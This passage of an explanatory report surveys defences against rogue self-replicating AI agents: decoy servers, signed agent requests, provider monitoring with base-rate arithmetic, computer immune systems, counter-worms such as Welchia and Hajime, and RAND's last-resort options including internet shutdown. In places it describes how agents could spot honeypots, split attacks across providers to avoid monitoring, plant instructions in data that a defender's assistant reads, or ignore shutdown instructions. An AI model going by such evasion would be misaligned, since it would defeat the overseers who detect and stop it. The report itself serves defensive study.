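There is clearly demand for one such resource, free inference. *OllamaDrama* (2026) reports on four decoys that imitated servers running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models. An unprotected Ollama server gives free inference to anyone, including a personality self-replicator, which has to rent or steal its inference. Between June 29 and September 20, 2026, the decoys logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses, or about 870 a day for each decoy. The study counts interactions, not agents, so it is evidence that attackers look for free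 inference but not that any of them were AI agents.

Decoys rarely raise false alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to use them. But an alarm only means that the visitor is suspicious. Palisade's servers received millions of hostile visits from ordinary scripts. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also describe distinguishing agents with a human operator from those without one as an unsolved problem. Defenders may have to treat both kinds of agent alike until they have looked for an operator.

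Agents may also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an AI hacking tool recognized 97% of common honeypots when its prompt listed the warning signs, and 19% when it didn't. Agents that exchange messages could also share the addresses of known decoys. Mittelsteadt and colleagues, however, cite a study in which all 120 human professional security testers interacted with decoys on a network, even those told to expect them.

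Avoiding decoys also slows an agent's copying. Real machines with weak passwords look much like decoys, so an agent that stays away from anything suspicious gives up many of its easiest targets. Cheap decoys could therefore lower R a little even if they never catch anything. Elaborate decoys that run real software can cost millions of dollars to operate on a large scale.

### Agents that sign their requests

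The opposite approach is to verify honest agents. Websites have traditionally recognized automated visitors by the name they send with each request, which any program can copy. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a more reliable method called Web Bot Auth. An agent's operator publishes a public key on its own website and signs each request with the matching private key. The receiving site looks up the public key and checks the signature, which another program cannot produce without the private key.

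Large companies have begun to use the method, although it is not yet a finished standard. *Web Bot Auth*, from specification.website, reports that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, adopted the draft in September 2026. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, already checks signatures, and a growing number of major crawlers sign their requests. Akamai, which also handles website traffic, lets its customers allow, delay, challenge or block the bots it has verified.

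However, crawlers are a poor guide to what agents do. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* summarizes a study by HUMAN Security, a bot-detection company, which found that in 2025 about 68% of AI-driven traffic came from crawlers that collect training data and 32% from programs that collect data for immediate use. Agents that carried out tasks in a browser made up about 1.7%. Even if every crawler signed its requests, most agents could still be unsigned, and nobody appears to have published the share of agents that sign.

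A Web Bot Auth signature identifies only the organization behind an agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) adds an "agent card" with more information, which would let investigators link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer. A registry could list valid identifiers and cancel those of compromised agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) leaves open whether such a registry is needed and where services should require identifiers.

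Mittelsteadt and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an imaginary hospital whose agent submits insurance claims. The agent's identifier lists what the agent may do. When the agent starts asking for patients' old insurance records, the insurer sees that it lacks permission, blocks it and calls the hospital, which discovers that an attacker has taken over the agent. A feral agent using a stolen identifier could be detected the same way if it did something the original agent was not allowed to do.

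Identifiers for individual agents are less widespread than signatures. Microsoft offers companies identifiers for managing their own agents, and its software flags events such as a sudden increase in logins. Dozens of incompatible schemes compete for use between organizations, and none has a clear lead. Mittelsteadt and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that agents still operated largely without lasting identifiers that others could verify. They want banks and hospitals to be the first to require such identifiers, because regulators already oversee both.

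### Why a missing signature proves little

A missing signature helps a website identify rogue agents only when nearly all honest agents sign. Suppose a website receives 10,000 agents, of which 100 are rogue and never sign. If 20% of the honest agents sign, 7,920 honest agents remain unsigned. Rogue agents then make up about 1.2% of the unsigned agents, compared with 1% of all agents, so a missing signature gives the website almost no reason to suspect an agent. If 99% of the honest agents sign, only 99 remain unsigned, and about half of all unsigned agents are rogue.

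That will take time, partly because many honest agents have no easy way to identify themselves. PPC Land reports that Anthropic's Chrome extension produced 18.6% of the agent traffic that HUMAN Security measured in May 2026. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, a website may be unable to tell an agent in an ordinary browser session from the person using the browser.

Some developers also hide their agents because many websites block bots. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 leading agents, found six that imitated human visitors. The developers of those six may be slow to adopt a voluntary scheme. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of the 30 agents had formal safety documents of their own.

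A valid signature does not prove that an agent is harmless. A feral agent with a website could publish its own key. Websites could still limit how much a new or unknown key may do, so an agent that kept changing keys to escape a bad reputation would remain under those limits.

### What cloud and model providers can see

Cloud companies and model providers can observe their customers even if those customers don't identify themselves. A cloud company can see how quickly an account adds servers, whether one server orders the next, and whether supposedly unrelated accounts share a payment card or log in from the same address. These signs can suggest a rogue agent, but honest companies also use software that orders identical servers when demand rises.

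A model provider has more revealing evidence because it receives the agent's instructions with every request. It could search for apparently unconnected accounts that send the same long passages, as new copies of a personality self-replicator would. It would first have to exclude the standard text of popular frameworks such as OpenClaw, which thousands of honest customers also send. Matching the copies would also become harder as they rewrote their memories.

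Providers can catch serious misuse of their models, as their threat reports show. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations. Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese state and found that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. It could see much of the campaign because the attackers had relied on its models. Google documented malware called PROMPTFLUX that prompted Google's Gemini model every hour to rewrite the malware's entire code, a regular pattern that a provider can look for.

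People were behind all of these attacks. These are only the attacks that the companies noticed, so they don't show how often a provider would miss an agent that used its model sparingly and did nothing obviously criminal.

Attackers can also divide their work among providers, so that each request looks innocent on its own. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe an attack on the Mexican government that used both Claude Code and GPT-4.1, so neither company could see all of it. They also cite an experiment in which two older models wrote malicious code in 43% of attempts when they divided the task, compared with 3% when either worked alone. Providers could find such attacks by comparing suspicious accounts, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an international exchange for this purpose.

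An exchange would not help with an open-weight model running on the agent's own hardware. The developer that released the weights receives no requests and may never learn that the agent exists. A company that hosts the model for customers can see their requests, but a replicator on stolen machines has no such host. Pasquini and colleagues mention a campaign that ran on a DeepSeek model, which Palo Alto Networks identified from logs that the attacker had left exposed by mistake. Without such a mistake, defenders have to rely on decoys, network traffic and the owners of the machines.

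### The base-rate problem

Because feral agents are rare, most freezes in the payment wallet example were mistaken, and a large provider would face even more false alarms. Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions a day, 100 of which belong to rogue agents. Its detector catches 99% of the rogue sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Each day it raises 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the provider needs about 210 people working eight-hour days.

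A perfect detection rate would add only one correct alarm, while a false-alarm rate ten times lower would remove 9,000 false ones. Before any alarm, the odds that a session is rogue are about 1 to 100,000. A signal multiplies these odds by its rate in rogue sessions divided by its rate in honest ones. An alarm from the detector multiplies them by 0.99/0.001 = 990, which brings them to about 1 to 101. A missing signature multiplies them by only 1.25 if 20% of honest agents sign and no rogue agents do.

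A second signal can therefore make a large difference. Suppose the provider also checks whether a flagged account shares a payment card with other suspicious accounts, and that 90% of rogue sessions but only 1% of honest ones come from accounts that do. The table shows the result and two variations.

| Signal in the invented example | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
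|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 99 | About 10,000 | 1% |
| Detector and an independent second check | 89 | 100 | 47% |
| Detector and a second check that repeats a fifth of its mistakes | 89 | 2,000 | 4% |
| Decoy password alone | 5 | 10 | 33% |

The second check works well only if its errors differ from those of the first, as with layered defenses. A legitimate company that starts hundreds of servers every night from several accounts might be flagged by both checks. Watching an account for longer has the same limitation, because an honest program that triggers an alarm on Monday will probably trigger it again on Tuesday.

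The last row is for a decoy password, on the assumption that 5% of rogue sessions try it and one honest session in a million does so by accident. The decoy misses 95% of rogue sessions, but a third of its alarms are real, and one person could check all the alarms in a morning. Each confirmed case could then lead to others that share its payment method, instructions or server settings, so a detector that misses most copies can still be useful.

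Security teams already struggle with false alarms. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and left 67% unreviewed. In one controlled test, analysts with an AI assistant finished investigations 45% to 61% faster, and experimental AI systems have roughly halved the alerts that people need to review. But halving 10,000 false alarms still leaves 5,000, so these tools can't replace better signals. An intruder might also use Palisade's technique against the defender by hiding instructions in the data that the assistant reads.

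As with payment holds, the response can depend on the strength of the evidence. If an account looks only slightly suspicious, a cloud company could stop it from adding servers until the customer answers a question, which would keep a replicator from growing in the meantime. Waiting for certainty before acting would lengthen the detection delays seen in the 2026 breaches.

### Monitoring and privacy

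The main objection to provider monitoring is that companies would have to examine everyone's activity to find a few rogue agents. A search for similar prompts would cover the medical questions, legal documents and business plans that people give AI models, and an employee could end up reading an innocent prompt that happened to match. Permanent agent identifiers could also let websites follow a person's agent around the internet. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* raises the possibility that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

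One reply is that defenders often do not need to know who someone is. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a system that lets a website recognize wanted automated visitors and limit how often they return, without connecting a request to a particular sender. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point to methods that would let a central body notice the same agent in several incident reports without learning which organizations filed them. They acknowledge that these methods add complexity and that few organizations use them yet.

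Anonymity makes some investigations harder, because a website that cannot link two requests cannot follow a feral agent from one to the next. A limit on each visitor would still slow the agent down. A reasonable compromise is to keep ordinary visits anonymous but require an identity for the actions that a growing population needs most, such as ordering servers or opening payment accounts.

Model providers could reduce the intrusion in a similar way by having software convert long passages of instructions into short codes and compare the codes. Staff would read the text only after codes from several unrelated accounts matched. This method would miss copies that had reworded their instructions, and customers would have to trust the provider to follow its own rules unless an outside auditor checked. Decoys avoid most of these problems because they hold no honest customer's data, so they are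 worth using widely even though each one catches little.

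## Counter-worms and computer immune systems: software that hunts software

Catching a rogue agent achieves little if its copies keep spreading while people decide how to respond. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have used the immune system as a model for software that automatically finds and removes intruders, including ones nobody has seen before. A riskier version is the counter-worm, which spreads by itself from machine to machine to remove or block other self-spreading software.

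### Random detectors for changed files

The immune system recognizes foreign proteins partly with T cells, white blood cells whose receptors have partly random shapes. Some of these receptors fit the body's own proteins, but the T cells that react to those proteins die as they mature in an organ called the thymus. The surviving cells can respond to almost anything foreign without a list of what to look for.

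Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, turned this process into a way of noticing changes to files. Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, calls it the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the protected file into short strings of equal length.
2. Generate random strings and discard any that match a string from the file.
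3. Keep the remaining strings as detectors.
4. Compare the detectors with the file regularly. A match means that something has changed.

Exact matches would be too rare to be useful, so two strings count as matching if they agree in a set number of consecutive positions. With strings of 32 bits and a rule of eight consecutive positions, two random strings match about 5% of the time. The chance that N detectors all miss a randomly changed string is therefore about 0.95ᴺ, or 9% for 46 detectors, regardless of the file's size.

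Detectors for a larger file take more work to make, because more of the random strings match the file and have to be discarded. Forrest and colleagues generated about 35,000 random strings to get 46 usable detectors for a file of only 512 bytes. Those 46 caught 84% of the smallest changes, somewhat fewer than predicted. Real viruses were easier to catch because they changed more of the file. A set of ten detectors detected the Timid virus in all 100 trials.

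The method's main advantage is that every computer can have different detectors. An intruder that gets past one computer's detectors may still trigger those on the next, so each computer needs only a few. But some changes escape detection no matter how many detectors there are. D'haeseleer proved in *An Immunological Approach to Change Detection Theory* that many matching rules leave "holes," which are foreign strings that no valid detector can match, because any detector that did would also match the protected file.

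The method works only on files that are clean at the start and rarely change. The system software of a TV box meets both conditions, so a manufacturer could use such detectors to detect a replicator that modified it. They would be useless on a server that an agent rents, where all the files belong to the agent.

### Normal behavior as a signature

Programs can do harm without changing a protected file. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, therefore looked at what programs do while they run. A program makes a system call to have the operating system do something, such as open a file. The researchers recorded about 1.5 million calls while sendmail, a program that delivers email, handled 112 test messages. They noted which calls followed one another within a short window. A database of about 1,500 entries was enough to describe sendmail's normal behavior.

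They then measured how many combinations in new recordings were missing from the database. The results below are for windows of six calls.

| What the researchers recorded | Combinations missing from the database |
|---|---|
| Other ordinary programs, compared with sendmail | 5% to 32% |
| Successful attacks on sendmail and a printing program | 0.3% to 4.2% |
| Failed attacks on sendmail | 0.4% and 1.7% |
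| Two email addresses that forward to each other in a loop | 1.8% |

The forwarding loop, an error rather than an attack, looked more unusual than some of the successful attacks, so a threshold high enough to ignore it would have missed those attacks. The researchers also analyzed the recordings afterward and chose the test messages themselves, so the experiment does not show how many false alarms the method would raise on a busy mail server.

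Forrest and colleagues expected their method to miss an intruder who logged in to someone else's account, because the programs would then behave normally. This is a serious gap in a defense against feral agents, which may use stolen passwords. Normal behavior would also be harder to define for honest AI agents than for a mail program like sendmail, because an agent may do something new for each request.

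### IBM's automatic virus laboratory

Jeffrey Kephart at IBM thought that recognizing "self" was not enough. Computer users constantly install and update software, so a system that rejected everything unfamiliar would be intolerable. In *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers*, he proposed treating unfamiliar software as harmless until there was evidence that it contained a virus. He argued that a false alarm could do more harm than a virus, since users might erase good programs or stop using protection.

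His design starts with software that watches for changed files and virus-like behavior. If something looks suspicious, the software scans for known viruses and removes any it finds. If it finds none, it tries to capture a sample by opening, copying and running decoy programs that a virus is likely to infect. A changed decoy almost certainly contains a new virus.

The system then compares the infected decoys to determine how the virus attaches itself to a program and which bytes stay the same in every copy. From those bytes it chooses a signature, usually 16 or 24 bytes long. To avoid false alarms, it uses half a gigabyte of ordinary programs to estimate how likely each candidate is to appear in one, and picks the least likely. After testing, the system stores the signature and repair instructions in a database so that it can handle the same virus much faster next time.

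IBM used most of these parts in its laboratory before it sold them as a complete system. In three years, the decoys captured more than 2,000 viruses, and the software extracted signatures for about 1,500. Kephart reported that one expert working half-time could keep up with new viruses, while some competitors employed a dozen or more. According to Kephart's *Biologically Inspired Defenses Against Computer Viruses*, the immune system was still a prototype in 1995, although IBM's commercial product already included a neural network that detected viruses.

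The security company Symantec brought the idea to market with a product that combined its antivirus software with IBM's automatic analysis, according to *Symantec Releases Digital Immune System* (Bekker, 1999). *Automated Virus Busters* (MIT Technology Review, 2000) reports that Symantec's staff had needed six hours to produce a cure for Melissa, a virus that spread by email in 1999, and that IBM's system could do it in 40 minutes.

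This improvement would matter a great deal against AI replicators. In Palisade's simulation, which gives an upper limit on their speed, the population doubles every 53 minutes. At that rate, it would grow about 110-fold in six hours but only 1.7-fold in 40 minutes. A 40-minute response would still have been too slow for Slammer, however.

Handling the volume of samples was harder than analyzing each one. During an outbreak, customers can submit a thousand times as many samples as usual, which would overwhelm the laboratory. IBM and Symantec therefore built gateways that compare each sample with those already analyzed and return an existing cure if there is one. These gateways would be much less useful against a population of agents that all differ, because each sample would need its own analysis.

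A captured agent could still be valuable because its files might contain stolen passwords, wallet addresses and the names of its accounts. Other companies could block these even if the next copy had different instructions. Defenders would have to share this information quickly, before other copies replaced the passwords, wallets and accounts.

### The kill signal

The Symantec product depended on a central laboratory, unlike the immune system, in which cells react to an infection locally. Kephart had also proposed a less centralized method, the kill signal. A computer that finds a virus removes it and sends its neighbors a warning with the virus's signature and repair instructions. Infected neighbors do the same, while healthy ones install the protection but do not pass the warning on, so the warning follows the virus and stops spreading where the infection ends.

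When Kephart described the kill signal, he had tested it only in theoretical models, where it worked especially well if each computer had contact with few others. On the open internet, a worm can jump to any address, so the computers that need a warning may not be neighbors of the one that sends it. Agents that rent servers leave even less of a trail for the signal to follow. A false alarm, a bug or a malicious user could also trigger a wrong signal that spreads through the network, and Kephart left safeguards against this for further study.

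The kill signal spreads only between computers that already run the immune system, presumably with their owners' permission. Counter-worms don't have this limit.

### Welchia

In August 2003, a worm called Blaster began to spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched about a month earlier. A second worm, Welchia, followed a week later. According to Smarter MSP, a blog for companies that manage computer systems, Welchia entered through the same flaw, downloaded Microsoft's patch and removed Blaster if it was there. It was programmed to delete itself on January 1, 2004.

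Welchia searched for more computers by sending huge numbers of pings, short messages that check whether a machine is there. On August 18, it reached the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, which connected the Navy's onshore computers. Blaster had not infected this network, so Welchia had nothing to remove, but Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that web services on 50,000 PCs came almost to a standstill.

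Accounts of the damage differ. Weaver (2003), a computer scientist at Berkeley, cited a report that three-quarters of the network was unusable. Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003) reports intermittent connection problems but says people could still use programs on their own computers. The Navy told IT World Canada that earlier statements about the network going offline were inaccurate and that only its unclassified part was affected. These accounts are compatible if traffic made email and websites unusable for many people without shutting down the network.

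The Navy contained Welchia within about a day, according to Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm* (2003). The Navy's contractor began installing Symantec's antivirus signature within minutes of receiving it, but many computers were already infected. *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* (Naraine, 2003) reports that the worm also temporarily crippled a State Department system for screening visa applicants in September. Welchia also forced Air Canada to check in passengers by hand, according to Smarter MSP.

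Most US agencies had avoided serious disruption from Blaster, which Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003) calls the slower of the two worms. Welchia, which was supposed to counter Blaster, did them more harm. A Navy captain called it "an unintentional denial-of-service attack," meaning a flood of traffic that makes a system unusable. Weaver thought the Navy case should end the argument for defensive worms.

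The case against Welchia is strong but incomplete. Welchia's benefits are hard to measure because a computer it patched looks much like one whose owner installed the patch. Without the worm, some of those computers would probably have stayed open to Blaster or later worms for months. A better-written worm could have caused less disruption by searching more slowly, but it would have reached fewer computers before Blaster did. A counter-worm's author therefore has to weigh speed against disruption without being able to test the worm on the whole internet.

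### Hajime

Hajime, which researchers discovered in October 2016, competed with Mirai for household devices. Like Mirai, it logged in with factory-set passwords, but it then blocked several of the network ports that Mirai and similar worms used. In a message on infected devices, Hajime's author claimed to be a "white hat," a hacker with good intentions. By April 2017, the security company Kaspersky had counted almost 300,000 infected devices, and researchers had found no attack code in the worm.

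Hajime did not cause a disruption comparable to Welchia's, and it could slow Mirai's spread by occupying devices. If it held half of the devices Mirai could infect, it would cut Mirai's R by about half. This protection lasted only until a device restarted, because Hajime, like Mirai, ran in working memory. Hajime also did not change the weak password, so the restarted device was open to whichever worm arrived next.

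An unknown person also retained control of the devices. The devices passed files and instructions to one another without a central server, so police could not easily have taken over the network if the author had decided to use it for attacks. Owners had no reason to trust the message, and most would never have seen it.

### Consent and liability

Welchia and Hajime entered computers without permission, which is a crime in many countries even if the intruder means to help. One reason for the rule is that an outsider cannot know what a computer is used for. A restart or a blocked port that is harmless on a home camera could interrupt a medical device or a factory.

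Owners also have reason to delay repairs, because a bad update can break other software. The Navy had spent the month before Welchia testing Microsoft's patch and had planned to install it the week the worm struck. Route Fifty quotes a captain on the Navy's caution: "Usually, it rewards you; sometimes it penalizes you." Welchia took the decision of when to patch away from owners, including those who had nearly finished testing.

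A business that loses money because of a counter-worm may have nobody to sue, since the worm's author has every reason to stay anonymous. The FBI's removal of PlugX is a better model, because the FBI tested the command, obtained warrants and notified the computers' owners. These steps took time, and none of them would be possible for software that chooses its own next target.

| Defender | Does it spread by itself? | Had owners agreed? | Main result or risk |
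|---|---|---|---|
| IBM and Symantec's immune system | No, a central laboratory sends updates | Yes | A cure in 40 minutes instead of six hours |
| Kephart's kill signal | Only the warning, between participating computers | Yes | Effective in models, but a false signal could spread |
| Welchia | Yes | No | Removed Blaster but overloaded networks |
| Hajime | Yes | No | Blocked Mirai until a restart, under an unknown person's control |

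### AI defenders in 2025 and 2026

Recent AI defenders mostly work on systems with the owners' permission. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 attack on its servers, it first tried to analyze the logs with leading commercial models. As ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, explains, the details of the attack triggered the models' safety filters. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers.

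Accounts differ on how much this helped. Hugging Face's head of machine learning, Yacine Jernite, told CNBC that the model let the company contain the attack very quickly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel examined the published reports and found no evidence that open models had provided significant defense in real time. ChinaTalk concludes that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 mostly after the attack, to work out what had happened. That seems likely, but faster analysis could still have helped the company find stolen credentials it needed to cancel.

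The case is better evidence that safety filters can hold back defenders more than attackers. OpenAI's agents ran without the usual safeguards, while the company they attacked could not get help from models that had them. A feral agent with an open-weight model would have the same advantage. Providers could reduce that advantage by giving verified security teams access to less restricted models before an emergency. GLM-5.2 is also the model that completed Anthropic's replication test, so keeping such models from attackers would keep them from defenders too.

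Automatic repair has more measurable results. In August 2025, the US defense research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and patch flaws without human help. The seven finalists together found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in open-source software, and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, so even small software projects could afford regular checks.

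However, a shortage of patches was not the main problem in the cases described so far. Slammer and Blaster both exploited flaws that already had patches. AI can speed up writing and testing a patch, but someone still has to install it, and many cheap TV boxes never receive updates. Attackers can also use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. Guan and colleagues' worm used newly published security notices to break into machines, so faster patching could put owners who update slowly in more danger.

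Chinese experts quoted by ChinaTalk want AI defenders to act as well as advise. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under China's industry ministry, recommends automatic isolation and treating every agent as a possible insider threat. Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360, suggests that companies run a separate security agent to watch the agents that do their work. Either measure could stop an agent inside a company within seconds, but a false alarm would stop legitimate work just as quickly.

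### How well the analogy fits

In *Principles of a Computer Immune System*, Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest (1997) drew design principles from the body's immune system but warned against copying it too closely. For instance, the body only has to survive, while a computer system must also keep secrets. Several features of the immune system apply to feral agents, some more than others.

The immune system remembers infections by keeping cells that recognize the same germ, so the body eliminates it faster next time. IBM's database of signatures did the same for computer viruses and their close variants. This approach would work on a replicator whose weights never change, but less well on one that rewrites its instructions. Agents can also have a memory, like the inherited notes in Anthropic's experiment.

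People's immune systems differ, so one germ rarely defeats everyone. Using different detectors can protect cloud companies in a similar way. Suppose ten companies each have a 20% chance of noticing an agent that uses all of them. At least one notices it 89% of the time if their detectors are independent, but only 20% of the time if all ten use the same detector. Many companies buy security software from the same few suppliers because that is cheaper. Even with different detectors, one company's discovery helps the others only if that company warns them.

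**Local action.** Immune cells can act wherever they find an infection because they all belong to the same body. Computers on the internet belong to millions of owners, so a defender that finds an infected machine often has no right to intervene. Somayaji and colleagues' designs therefore cover only single computers or networks of mutually trusting computers. This part of the analogy fits well within a single cloud company.

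**Autoimmunity.** The body can lose some healthy cells because it has plenty of replacements, but a person's only copy of a program or document can't be replaced. Somayaji and colleagues suggest that a defender could slow or suspend a suspicious program instead of killing it, and shut down whole machines only where most are interchangeable. Cloud servers are often interchangeable because their owners can rebuild them from clean copies, but a household has one router.

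Even security software that owners choose to install can cause great damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update didn't copy itself from machine to machine, and the company withdrew it in little more than an hour, but many computers needed manual repairs. Self-replicating security software with a similar fault would be much harder to withdraw.

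Immune cells multiply to fight infection, but in leukemia and lymphoma they keep multiplying when they should stop. Somayaji and colleagues recognized that some defenders that copy themselves between computers might also go rogue, and proposed that the defenders monitor one another. This could catch a single faulty copy, but not a fault that all the copies share, because the copies doing the monitoring would have it too.

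### Should defenders copy themselves?

Defenders are copied because a fixed number of them cannot keep up with a growing number of intruders, a problem Somayaji and colleagues call "the numbers game". In the earlier invented example, defenders would have to remove a quarter of the feral population each day, on top of existing losses, to stop its growth. If one defender can remove one copy a day, three defenders are enough for ten copies, but 11,000 copies require 2,750. At $24 to $48 a day each, the 2,750 defenders would cost $66,000 to $132,000 a day.

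Some AI safety researchers have suggested that such an immune system would be easy to start, because anyone can launch a personality self-replicator, including a protective one. Others object that the body recognizes and feeds its immune cells, while a protective agent would have to compete with hostile agents for the same servers and money. It would also have to use some of those resources for protection, whereas a hostile agent could use everything it had to survive and copy itself.

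If protective agents spent a fifth of their resources on their duty, their copying rate would fall from 0.30 to 0.24 a day. Starting from equal numbers, hostile agents still copying at 0.30 would outnumber them by more than five to one after 28 days, if neither side removed the other. Selection would also favor protective agents that neglected their duty, because they would multiply faster than those that performed it, so the protective population could gradually become like the hostile one.

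The proposed reply is for people to give protective agents the privileged position they lack. Cloud companies, model providers and donors could give them computing power and money while denying both to hostile agents. Protective agents would first have to prove they are legitimate. A password would eventually leak, so a recognized security organization could instead issue each agent a signed certificate that expires after a fixed time. An agent might also prove its legitimacy by running on the organization's own servers.

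Shorter-lived certificates reduce the number of compromised protective agents that hold valid ones. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 protective agents go rogue or fall under an attacker's control each day. If certificates last 30 days and none are revoked early, about 150 such agents would hold a valid one at any time. If certificates last one day, about five would. But agents with short-lived certificates must contact the issuer more often to renew them, so an attacker could disable the defenders by blocking that contact.

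When a rogue defender's certificate expired, participating companies would stop supporting it, but it might keep running. Under the proposal, defenders should also shut themselves down when their certificates expire. Welchia's deletion date was a crude version of this, but it did not help the Navy in August. An altered copy might also ignore the instruction to shut down.

If companies pay for the defenders, there is little reason to let them copy themselves. A provider could start every copy from the same tested original and replace each copy daily. The number of defenders would then depend on the budget instead of on how well they reproduce, and a harmful change in one copy would disappear when that copy was replaced. Letting defenders reproduce seemed like a bad idea at first glance even to the researcher who suggested certificates.

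Such defenders would work best inside cloud companies and model providers, which can see suspicious accounts and have the right to close them. They would be much less useful on hijacked household devices, where a defender without the owner's permission would have to break in, as Welchia did. Governments might consider such break-ins only in an extreme emergency. They might then also use "hunter-killer AI", the research organization RAND's term for AI built to find and disable a rogue AI.

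## RAND's study of last-resort options: hunter-killer AI and internet shutdown

Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), written for RAND, examines four extreme measures: hunter-killer AI, software that uses up the computing power a rogue AI needs, an internet shutdown, and high-altitude nuclear explosions that damage electronics. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), Vermeer complains that people propose such "wild options" without considering whether they would work or would cause as many problems as they solve.

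### The emergency RAND assumed

Vermeer considered only measures that could have a worldwide effect and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. His pessimistic conclusions therefore don't cover local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center, which he thinks are probably an essential part of any response.

In the RAND study's scenario, a rogue AI has spread around the world or soon will, and the authorities have concluded that it is about to cause a catastrophe. The AI might control important physical systems and be able to survive without people to maintain its hardware.

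The feral populations that current evidence makes plausible would be much weaker than the AI Vermeer describes. A small model on TV boxes might need days to make one copy, and it would stop if people unplugged the boxes. Such a population would justify much less collateral damage, and officials might not agree that it was an emergency. It would also depend on ordinary accounts and internet connections, so some measures that would fail against the AI Vermeer describes could work against it.

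### Digital vermin and hunter-killer AI

"Digital vermin," an idea Vermeer credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, are programs that would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and run useless calculations, leaving less processing power for a rogue AI on the same machines. The vermin would have to break into machines and modify themselves to suit new ones. Ideally, they would also have a kill switch, but Vermeer considers it optional because the AI might find the switch and use it to shut them down.

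Vermin would be a poor choice against a weak population. They would slow down the owners' programs as well as the agents, and someone would have to clean them up afterward. They would also have trouble reaching an agent on a properly secured rented server.

Hunter-killer AI would instead look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. According to Vermeer, it would need to break into machines and remain there, defeat an adaptive opponent, and stay under human control. He suspects the last two requirements conflict, because an AI that must respect limits may lose to one without them.

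Computing power would be the hunter's one major advantage, since a government could give it whole data centers while the rogue AI had to find whatever it could. This advantage would be enormous against a population on household devices, which have very little computing power. However, the hunter would still need permission to enter someone's home network, and extra computing power would be of limited help in getting past the router.

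The conflict between strength and control would also be less severe against a weak population. If copies take days to reproduce, a person could approve each removal without falling far behind, at least while the population is small. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other options he considers, but he calls them highly speculative.

### Shutting down the internet

Vermeer describes three ways to shut down the internet, which a government could combine. The first disrupts routing between the many separate networks that make up the internet. These networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone companies withdrew these announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need to control almost all of these companies at the same time, and most are probably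 based abroad. Automatic monitoring might also reverse the changes.

A government could also attack the certificates behind BGPsec, a security system for routing that relies on five regional registries. But few networks use BGPsec. In a 2022 survey of members of a routing-security program, only 15% had reviewed or tested it.

Another target is the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine are headquartered in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer considers this approach more feasible than an attack on routing. However, many other servers keep copies of the records, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. An AI that had saved the numerical addresses would not need DNS.

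The remaining approach is to disconnect cables and the exchange points where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would disrupt a significant majority of traffic. He considers complete disconnection physically impossible in the time available, because private links and satellites would still work.

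None of these methods removes the AI from the machines it already occupies. Defenders would have to do that separately, without the internet to coordinate their work, while hospitals, banks and power companies dealt with the same outage.

A shutdown might achieve little even if it worked perfectly. In the earlier invented population of 11,000 copies, each copy makes 0.30 new copies a day and 5% of copies disappear each day. If a shutdown stops all copying for ten days and removal continues at the same rate, about 6,700 copies remain. The population is back at 11,000 two days after the internet returns. Personality self-replicators could do nothing during the shutdown because they could not reach their model providers, but their files would still be on the servers afterward.

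### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can induce damaging voltages in electronics over a wide area. Near the pulse's maximum strength of about 50,000 volts per meter, a one-centimeter antenna would pick up about 500 volts.

The pulse from one explosion could affect more than a million square kilometers, but it would exceed 75% of its maximum strength over only about 100,000. Vermeer calculates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Buildings also protect the electronics inside them. Metal siding without windows, for example, reduces the field tenfold, so data centers might survive while the power grid around them failed.

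The greatest danger is retaliation. Other nuclear powers could not distinguish the explosions from the start of a nuclear war, so the United States would need to convince them of its intentions in advance. The attack would also have to damage the AI more than it damaged people's ability to fight it. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the necessary conditions would hold.

### Which objections apply to smaller measures

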